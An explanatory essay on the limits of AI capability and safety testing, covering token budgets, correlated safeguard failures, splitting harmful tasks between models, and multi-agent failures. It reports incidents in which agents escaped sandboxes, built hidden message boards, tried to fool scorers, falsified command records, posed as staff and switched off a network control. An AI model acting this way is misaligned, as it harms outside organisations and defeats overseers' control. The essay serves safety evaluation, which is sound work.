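An agent can also fail a long task because the test ends too early. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on each task, which keeps costs down and makes models comparable. AISI explains that until recently this limit seldom affected scores, because most models soon got stuck and more tokens didn't help them succeed.

For *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran models with token budgets from small to very large. Across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed for success rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and week-long work runs into billions. Any fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million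 would have recorded no completions and looked reassuring.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the leading models' estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. These horizons are for an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's headline figure uses. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in its earlier post, so the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks unless AISI has since added longer ones. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, which made the trend in horizons across the past year's models about 60% steeper. The apparent speed of progress therefore also depends on the limit that testers choose.

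AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit for its long-run comparisons, even though it understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often on the suite that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The low budget makes the tasks hard enough to separate the models, but the result shows only what a model can do with a small budget, and an attacker may have a large one.

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against budget, which would let readers see whether the score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. More computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and less where feedback is weak.

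### The cost of larger tests

Adding longer tasks is the most direct way to raise the ceiling, but people have to be timed on them. Having two experts attempt each of 30 month-long tasks would take 60 months of paid work, and some attempts would fail. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest cyber tasks. Model runs are also expensive. At the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6, a billion-token run would cost about $850, and six such runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $510,000. To reduce the cost of testing models, AISI has published a tool that stops testing where results are precise and continues where they are uncertain. It is also trying to forecast the results of high-budget runs from cheaper ones.

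METR released its latest enlarged task suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new tasks are estimated rather than timed, which is quicker but adds another source of error.

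Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Such a task leaves plenty of room for models to improve, but scoring it takes experts' time, and other experts might judge differently.

An open-ended target can also have a numerical score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human workers get the same improvement for their money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has no perfect score. It allowed each run up to $10,000, and the six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure has a problem at the bottom of the scale rather than the top, because small gains are hard to tell from chance. The apparent progress of two older models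 turned out to be noise. The estimate for human workers, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, is also very uncertain.

Defended networks would make cyber tests more realistic. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes defences on individual machines. Models got past some of these defences, but they left warning signs and struggled with long sequences of steps. Their results also varied widely between runs, so testers need more runs, and defences make each run more expensive. Adding defences also means new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers rerun the old models on the new network.

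Testers can use a real system instead of a simulated one. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. The models found several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. Nobody knew beforehand how many errors there were, so AISI couldn't tell what share the models had missed. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents access to the open internet to make testing realistic, and in July 2026 some of them acted against real people and organisations.

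Longer tasks would not close every gap, since METR's original ones involved no other agents at all.

### Acting on a lower bound

Test results can be enough to settle some decisions even after a model has completed the suite's hardest task. If a developer has promised extra protection for any model that can take over a small undefended network, the completed runs on "The Last Ones" are enough to require that protection, whatever else the model can do. The suite is inadequate only when the developer's threshold is above the hardest task, because the developer then has to decide what to assume about capabilities it can't measure.

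One answer is to take precautions until a harder test gives a reason to relax them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This reversed the usual burden of proof by treating uncertainty as a reason for protection. A harder outside test followed in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

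Critics of time horizons would say that this approach gives benchmarks too much credit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies, citing OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A high score is a lower bound on ability only for work that resembles the suite. A model with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" may fail at an hour of work that involves colleagues, unclear goals or knowledge of a particular company.

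This weakens the case for precaution more for some threats than for others. An attack on a computer network is closer to METR's tasks than most office work is, because the attacker can often check whether a step has worked. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, whereas a company that hands over its research to an AI needs good results nearly every time. Low reliability on messy work is therefore better evidence against rapid automation than against a successful attack.

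Once a model has completed every task in a suite, the conclusion that a developer "cannot rule out" a threat applies to every later model that does the same, so it can't help the developer decide which one needs the strictest controls. Those controls may also keep a model from people who defend networks, and AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. A developer can limit these problems by stating in advance which harder test could lift the restrictions, what result would be needed and who would run it.

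## Failures that need several weaknesses at once

The booking and messaging tools at Tarn Cottages each passed their own tests, but together they could lead a burglar to an empty house. A compound failure like this needs two or more weaknesses, events or actors at once, and each may look minor alone.

Some compound failures are chains, in which exploiting one weakness lets an attacker reach the next. A burglar who makes a cheap reservation learns where the key safe is and can then go after the key. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a chain, because OpenAI's agents had to escape an isolated test environment before they could attack the company.

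In other cases, one message gets past several safeguards at once. An attacker can also split a harmful task among several requests or models, so that no single request looks harmful.

Reliability engineers also separate shared failures from chains. In lecture notes on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes outside events that can disable several systems at once, such as fires and floods, from accident sequences in which one system's success or failure changes the odds that the next will fail. Split tasks have no close counterpart among accidents, because someone has to plan the split.

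### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose Tarn Cottages protects its door codes in three ways. One program screens incoming messages for impostors, the assistant refuses to give codes to people it can't identify, and a second program checks outgoing messages for codes. Each safeguard fails against 1 attack in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

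Now suppose that 1 attack in 1,000 is in Swahili and that none of the three safeguards works in Swahili. Each can still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100, with Swahili attacks accounting for a tenth of its failures. But all three fail together in about 1 in 1,000 attacks, a thousand times the rate calculated by multiplying their individual failure rates.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that defeats them all, then

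chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In the example, the shared cause contributes a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, and the separate failures add less than one in a million. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness, or making all of them perfect in English, would therefore change almost nothing. To reduce shared failures to one in a million without improving the individual safeguards, the company would have to cut β from 0.1 to 0.0001.

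Tarn Cottages would do better to add a safeguard that fails for different reasons. Zio lists diversity as one defence against shared failures, for example using equipment from different manufacturers or devices that work on different physical principles. Tarn Cottages could program the locks to release a code only after the guest confirms the booking from the phone number on file, a rule that works the same way in every language.

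The beta-factor model comes from nuclear engineering. A reactor may have several pumps for the same job, and Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause can undo the benefit of such backups. They date the first guideline on modelling these failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's method for quantifying them was weak, and Karl Fleming published the model the same year.

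In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to software in digital control systems. They explain that software components fail together when there is a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that exposes all of them to it. At Tarn Cottages, the cause might be a language model's poor Swahili, and the coupling mechanism would be that all three safeguards run on that model.

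The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard. Later models in nuclear engineering separately estimate how often two of three safeguards fail and how often all three do. Analysts base these estimates on records of past failures. Tarn Cottages has no such record, so its figure of one tenth is a guess. Attackers who learned of the weakness could also choose to write only in Swahili.

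### Testing safeguards separately and together

If staff run 10,000 attacks against each of the three safeguards separately, they will see about 100 failures of each. This gives them an accurate failure rate for each safeguard, but the totals don't show whether the same attacks got past more than one.

Evaluators can easily check for shared weaknesses by saving the 100 attacks that beat one safeguard and running them against another. If the safeguards fail independently, about one of the 100 should succeed again. If they share the weakness to Swahili, about 11 should succeed, the ten in Swahili and one by chance. Engineers do something similar with machines, and Zio's list of defences includes dedicated tests of the backup components after one of them has failed.

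If staff instead run every attack against the complete system, the outer safeguard keeps most attacks from reaching the inner ones. Of 520 attacks, the screening program would stop about 515, leaving about five to test the other two safeguards. If none of those succeeded, that would be only weak evidence that either safeguard works. Staff also need to test the inner safeguards with the outer one switched off, in case an attacker finds a way around it.

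Tests of complete systems also matter because some weaknesses exist only in the connections between parts. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on individual models and overlook how models interact with users and other software. At the design stage, for example, they want testers to ask how components might interact unexpectedly and what would happen outside the intended conditions. They base their argument on experience in computer security and don't report an experiment showing that teams working this way find more weaknesses.

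The audit of public benchmarks by Iyer and colleagues offers some support. Five of the 24 cells in their grid of attacks contain no attack types. They say two of the five are empty because an attacker would have to get past two kinds of defence at once, and that benchmarks testing one mechanism at a time will miss such attacks. Researchers have already demonstrated attacks that belong in one of these cells. Only two of the 507 attack types are explicitly composite, partly because the classification assigns each type to the single defence it gets around.

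Some tests do follow an attack from beginning to end, including those on AISI's cyber ranges.

### Splitting a task between models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two models together could produce something harmful that neither would produce alone. Leading models at the time could do difficult work but refused harmful requests, while weaker, freely available models rarely refused but often lacked the skill. The researchers gave the difficult, harmless part of each task to a leading model and the easy, harmful part to a weaker one.

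The largest experiment involved writing code with a deliberate security flaw. It used 300 cases (100 programming problems with three possible flaws each) and paired each of five weaker models with each of three versions of Claude 3. Other experiments covered hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets.

Each model also attempted the tasks alone, both in one request and with the task split into parts. Comparing against the split version shows whether a gain came from using two models or from splitting the task. The table gives the best result either model achieved alone with either method.

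| Task | Models | Best result alone | Result together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Llama 2 13B and Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 4.0% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 30.0% |

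Pairing Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus produced the largest gain on the flawed-code tasks, because Llama 2 70B lacked the skill and Opus refused. Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to make much use of the help. Mixtral could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, and help from Haiku did not increase that share.

Splitting a task into several requests to a single model lowered Mistral's success on flawed code from 24.3% to 17.0% but raised Haiku's success on hacking scripts from 5 of 130 tasks to 14. A test that presents the whole task in one request can therefore underestimate what a model will help with.

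The largest gains are probably too big to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. GPT-4, a language model that wrote none of the code, judged all of it, and Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to check the code without a language model's help. They judged the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which model had made each one. The tweet experiment is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because GPT-4 also stood in for the readers.

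The experiments are also dated. Success generally rose when either model in a pair was stronger, and freely available models have improved greatly since 2024. Some could probably now do the tasks in the experiments on their own. The danger from combining models would then shift to harder tasks, which the freely available models still can't do and the leading models still refuse. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to bypass the leading models' safeguards, so their results don't show that splitting a task was an attacker's best option.

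An ordinary safety test that scores each answer separately would have recorded no failures here, because the leading models gave harmless answers to harmless requests. To detect the problem, testers have to score the finished product and count the whole sequence of requests as one trial.

A developer can't fix this kind of failure by training a model to refuse more harmful requests, because the model receives only harmless ones. Refusing those would also turn away everyone who wants secure code for ordinary reasons. Jones and colleagues accept that the benefits of a capability may outweigh the help it gives attackers. They recommend that developers keep testing combinations after release, because every new model can be paired with all the existing ones.

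### Testing many combinations at once

The 24 cells in the grid of attacks can form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing every pair would take about 82,500 trials, and testing every triple about 605,000. If the order of attacks in a chain matters, there are twice as many pairs and six times as many triples to test. Using the 507 attack types instead of the cells gives 128,271 pairs and more than 21 million triples, before counting different orders.

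Software testers reduce such numbers by covering many combinations in each test. Suppose staff at Tarn Cottages want to vary the language, the length of the conversation and whether the assistant reads notes from other copies. There are eight possible setups, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Language | Length | Notes from other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | One message | No |
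| 2 | English | Three weeks | Yes |
| 3 | Swahili | One message | Yes |
| 4 | Swahili | Three weeks | No |

Test 4 will show if the assistant always fails in long Swahili conversations, but none of the four tests will reveal a failure that occurs only when those conversations also include notes from other copies of the assistant.

A set of tests like this is called a covering array, and the savings grow with the number of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example with ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 possible combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three settings, and each group of three has eight possible combinations of values, so there are 960 three-setting combinations to test. Each test covers 120 of these, so eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, but Kuhn and colleagues give an array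 that covers all 960 in 13 tests.

For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

Going from 10 settings to 100 only about doubles the number of tests needed to cover every combination of a given size. Covering larger combinations takes many more tests, because each setting added to the combination multiplies the number by about the number of values a setting can take. Random testing is less efficient. With ten settings of four values each, an array of 151 tests covers every combination of values for any three settings, whereas random testing would need more than 900.

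Covering arrays suit conditions that every conversation has, such as language and length, better than they suit attacks. A message that combined twelve kinds of attack would probably be easy to reject, and testers would learn little from the rejection about any two of them. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version for failures that depend on order, which covers sequences of events.

### How many factors a failure needs

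Covering every triple is only worthwhile if few failures need four or more factors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the guide by Kuhn and colleagues, began investigating this in 1999. The table shows, for each kind of software, the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors.

| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
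|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

The remaining failures needed five or six. Testing only pairs would have missed 3% of the failures in medical devices and 38% of those in network security. One medical device failed only when four conditions coincided, one of which was that 31 days had passed. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but adds that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

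Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures need few factors because a program's decisions seldom depend on many variables. In avionics software, 94% of the decision points they counted used one or two variables. A language model has no programmer-written decision points, and any word in a long conversation could affect its answer. The NIST figures are therefore not evidence that a model's failures need only a few factors.

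Covering arrays also require a short list of values for each setting. Testers can make such a list for language, available tools and conversation length, but not for the wording of a message. They must then know what a correct result looks like. They can easily check whether the assistant sent a door code, but it is harder to judge whether a long answer gave useful help with a crime.

Ordinary software usually fails whenever the right conditions occur, so one run of each test may be enough. But a language model may fail in only one run in 100 under the same conditions. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each of the 13 setups would take 13 × 299 = 3,887 clean trials, still far fewer than the 306,176 needed for all 1,024.

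Kuhn and colleagues suggest that as testers remove the simple failures, the ones that remain may need more factors to trigger them. The same may be true of AI systems. If developers mainly fix the weaknesses that their single-attack benchmarks reveal, compound failures should make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Testing every combination would never end, and most combinations are probably harmless. Mixtral gained nothing from Haiku's help with flawed code, and most pairs of functions in a booking system probably create no danger either. A developer who tested combinations at random would waste most of the money, but a developer can also choose them for a reason, and some reasons work better than others.

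Severity is a useful basis for choosing which weaknesses to combine only if staff apply it to the result of the combination, which they must first work out. The simplest approach, ranking individual weaknesses by the damage they might cause and combining the worst ones, would miss the problem at Tarn Cottages because a calendar of empty nights would rank near the bottom.

Looking for shared causes is a better way to find safeguards that might fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes how analysts group components with similar features, such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. AI developers could group safeguards that use the same underlying model, training data or supplier, and look for conditions that might defeat the whole group. Similarity alone doesn't prove that safeguards will fail together, and the regulator warns that uncertainties in the modelling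 can lead analysts to overestimate the risk. This approach also misses most chains, since the booking and messaging tools need not have anything in common.

For chains, it makes more sense to work back from the harm, as banks do in reverse stress testing. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that people planning an AI system state at the outset what they cannot allow it to do. Suppose Tarn Cottages decides that a stranger must never enter an empty house. The stranger would need a way in and to know when the house was empty. The way in could be a door code or the key in the safe, and the dates could come from the calendar or the assistant's replies. Engineers draw this reasoning as a diagram called a fault tree.

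The tree gives four combinations to test. If the assistant has 20 functions, there are 190 pairs, so the company has avoided testing most of them. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for all four would take about 1,200 clean trials. But the tree includes only harms and routes that someone has thought of. A covering array is a useful addition because it can expose a bad combination of conditions that nobody suspected, as long as each condition is on the list.

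Working back can also narrow the search for split tasks. A developer can list the parts of a harmful task and check which ones existing tools can already do. If every part is already easy, a new model adds little danger. If one part has so far been too difficult, the developer should test whether the new model will do it when the request looks harmless.

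## Failures that need many agents

Evaluators usually test an agent by itself. They start every run from the same clean state, score each run separately, and treat the runs as independent when they add up the results. Ten thousand such runs give a precise estimate of how often an agent fails when it works alone.

Tests of a single agent can't show a false note spreading between agents, as it did at Tarn Cottages, or one agent finishing an attack that another began. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

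### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Each agent ran in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

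Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They used flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's systems with exposed login details and further software flaws.

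OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to training runs two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training leaves a note in a shared software store, asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes, and a message board develops |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator rights over the store |
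| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the store crash. Staff discover the takeover, shut the store down and cancel the agents' access |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details for 14 Hugging Face users and posts them on the board |
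| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

The staff who handled the 27 June alert saw that agents were passing messages and using the store to move through the network. After the crash, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had taken, but agents found another the day after testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how much the messages mattered.

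In under 13 hours, the attacking agents went from running commands in a single Hugging Face process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents did together

More than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of its first message. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

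OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI instead describes them as looking for solutions. A test of one agent could reveal the same false belief, but not its effect on the plans of several hundred agents.

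The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of the total on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had taken on work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn from the result. A lone agent gains nothing from such an experiment, so a single-agent test would not reveal this behaviour.

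The group was not especially efficient. Its members sometimes got in each other's way, and by 13 July they had not found a general method of fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone, but they say further experiments are needed to know how hard those milestones were.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. These agents had already been using an unauthorised board, so they may not be representative of all agents.

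### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the breach to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that keeps failing has the same reason to look for help either way.

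The main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the agents that reasoned longer were more likely to use the board. OpenAI set these limits, so keener agents choosing to work longer can't explain the pattern. But a longer run gives an agent more time both to come across the board and to become stuck, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

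More agents then joined in because of messages from other agents. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning about an attack it had recognised as out of bounds: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and in rare cases agents had learned during training to improvise a channel when the tool was missing. The main model had also been in training while the earlier message board existed. The agents therefore began the July tests with a shared habit of improvising channels, even though OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes.

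OpenAI calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is only partly convincing. If OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the tasks, more than one in five had a task that no model had solved, so thousands of agents were stuck at about the same time. The causes also reinforced each other, which made the combination more likely. Persistent agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to leave messages, and those messages gave other agents a reason to persist.

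A similar group formed without a hacking test. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on a little-used German wiki while doing timed web searches. The agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the case was a misalignment incident. The researchers who found the posts believe this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, although the two may have had similar training.

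### What the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

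OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how OpenAI had handled the incident. Those parts of the account come from OpenAI's own report.

Within those limits, the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators noticed only small trials of this technique, but they can't rule out that they missed larger ones.

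Two gaps in the evidence matter most for judging whether the failure needed many agents. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, so there was no comparison group of agents that never found it. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't run it alone or in a smaller group to see whether it would behave the same way.

### Forty agents and a live website

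Three months later, agents attacked another organisation during a test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company. Trajectory wanted to know whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task with the model's built-in safeguards on. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory asked the agents to retrieve the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

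On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private test records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. It later found more than 200 attempts to reach the FrontierMath records. Trajectory learned what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

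The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy, reached the real site, and got around further blocks as Trajectory added them. The agents had also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done. In one case, an agent posted a way past the restrictions on a deliberately weak copy of the site, and another agent used it to obtain login details and complete the task.

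From 26 October, Epoch took part knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory also ran some agents in fully isolated environments with a mock control that blocked the network. These agents switched the control off in all three complete runs, though three out of three is consistent with a true rate as low as 37%. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all the tests on 2 November.

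Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch could measure the traffic to its own site but did not verify which models produced it. Trajectory attributed the traffic to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80, which may be a total for several rounds.

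These tests provide weaker evidence than the July breach does that a failure needed many agents. A single agent could have searched the site or posed as an employee, and having 40 agents do so at once may only have produced more of the same activity. The clearest example of joint success is the agent that completed its task using another agent's method. Trajectory also told the agents never to give up, so the tests don't show how often agents would behave this way under ordinary instructions.

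### How risk grows with the number of agents

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. For N agents that each have a probability p of doing so, the number expected to get out is

N × p

if they can't communicate. If the first to succeed tells all the others, and they all follow, the expected number becomes

N × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one agent finds the way out.

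| Agents | Chance that at least one finds a way out | Expected number out if separate | Expected number out if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 632 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 | Nearly 10,000 |

As long as escapes are rare, having ten times as many agents that communicate leads to about a hundred times as many escapes. A test with ten agents would almost always have no escapes, whether or not the agents could communicate.

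Real agents don't all read every message or act on the ones they read. Epidemiologists handle a similar problem with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. For agents, it is the number of agents that read a message multiplied by the chance that each reader acts on it and passes it on. If the reproduction number is below 1, the message usually dies out. If it is above 1, the message can spread through the whole group.

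Suppose every copy of the assistant at Tarn Cottages reads every note and has a 1 in 50 chance of repeating a false one. In a test with ten copies, the reproduction number, which is the average number of copies that repeat the note after one copy writes it, is 0.18. Only about 1.2 copies write the note on average, including the first. With 300 copies the reproduction number is about 6, so nearly all of them will usually end up repeating the note. The number reaches 1 at 51 copies, and above that a false note can spread widely. Tests with ten copies would not reveal this, however many were run.

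The 1 in 50 figure may depend on the size of the group. A claim repeated by twenty copies could be more persuasive than a claim from one, but a larger group could also be more likely to include a copy that checks the booking records and corrects the mistake. Staff can't tell which effect is stronger by observing a single copy.

Neither the July breach nor the October tests isolate the effect of the number of agents. In July, new batches of agents joined a board that was already busy, so later agents found both more agents and better tools. In October, the restrictions and the target changed between rounds. A controlled experiment would keep the model, tasks and computing budget the same and compare, for example, 300 separate agents with ten groups of 30 and one group of 300. If only the large group caused harm, its size or the communication within it would be the likely reason. Testers would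 still have to repeat the comparison, because one group could cause harm by chance.

### When a thousand agents are one trial

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of them. If the agents had acted independently, the true attack rate would probably lie between 3.2% and 3.8%. That range would be badly misleading as a forecast, because perhaps no agent would have attacked if nobody had started a message board, and thousands might have joined if the board had been easier to find.

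The agents' results depended on a few shared events, so the group is closer to one trial than to 20,000. The design effect, which corrects for clusters of similar prompts, leads to the same conclusion. For 1,000 agents whose results have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is about 900, so the group gives about as much information as one independent agent. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the group is equivalent to only about ten independent agents.

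When agents interact, a test with no failures is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a thousand independent agents run without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%. A thousand agents interacting in one group count as a single trial, so if that group doesn't fail, the same upper bound on the chance that a group fails is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten groups without a failure would lower the bound to 26%, and it would take 59 to get it below 5%.

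One large group of agents can still provide more than one piece of evidence about the steps that lead to a failure. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately broke through the inner wall of their sandboxes. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the one the attackers used. Since each step happened more than once, it was probably not a fluke for this model, although the agents all had the same training. A second group built on a different company's model, such as the one Trajectory reports, is better evidence of whether the behaviour is general than another thousand of OpenAI's agents would be.

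### What a many-agent test has to vary and measure

Testers can first check whether agents are isolated from each other. They can leave a harmless marker in one sandbox and look for it from another, which requires no AI. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to a store that didn't keep users' activity separate, so a check that included the store could have shown that one agent was able to leave messages for another.

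If agents can affect one another, by design or by accident, the test should vary the conditions that might turn one agent's failure into a group failure.

| Condition | Settings to compare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Messages may spread only in groups above a certain size |
| Shared resources | Separate or common storage, logins and memory | Any of these can become a way to communicate |
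| Communication | None, an approved tool, or messages written by the testers | Agents may act on a message that they would never have written |
| Tasks | Same or different, solvable or unsolvable | Agents that are stuck on the same problem have a reason to cooperate |

Agents also share the scoring system. OpenAI's agents had many different tasks, but a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them.

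Shared memory matters even when few agents run at once. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attack by an outsider who used an open-source framework to assign tasks to AI agents and record what each task learned. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks used 19 of them as starting points for something new. A test that wipes the memory after every run would record the 37 failures but miss the later attempts that built on them.

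To measure spread, testers can plant a false but harmless message and count how many agents repeat it. For example, staff at Tarn Cottages could write that all towels are now blue and see how many copies tell the others. A few runs are enough to estimate the reproduction number. The estimate is only rough, because an agent may repeat a claim about towels more readily than an instruction to break a rule.

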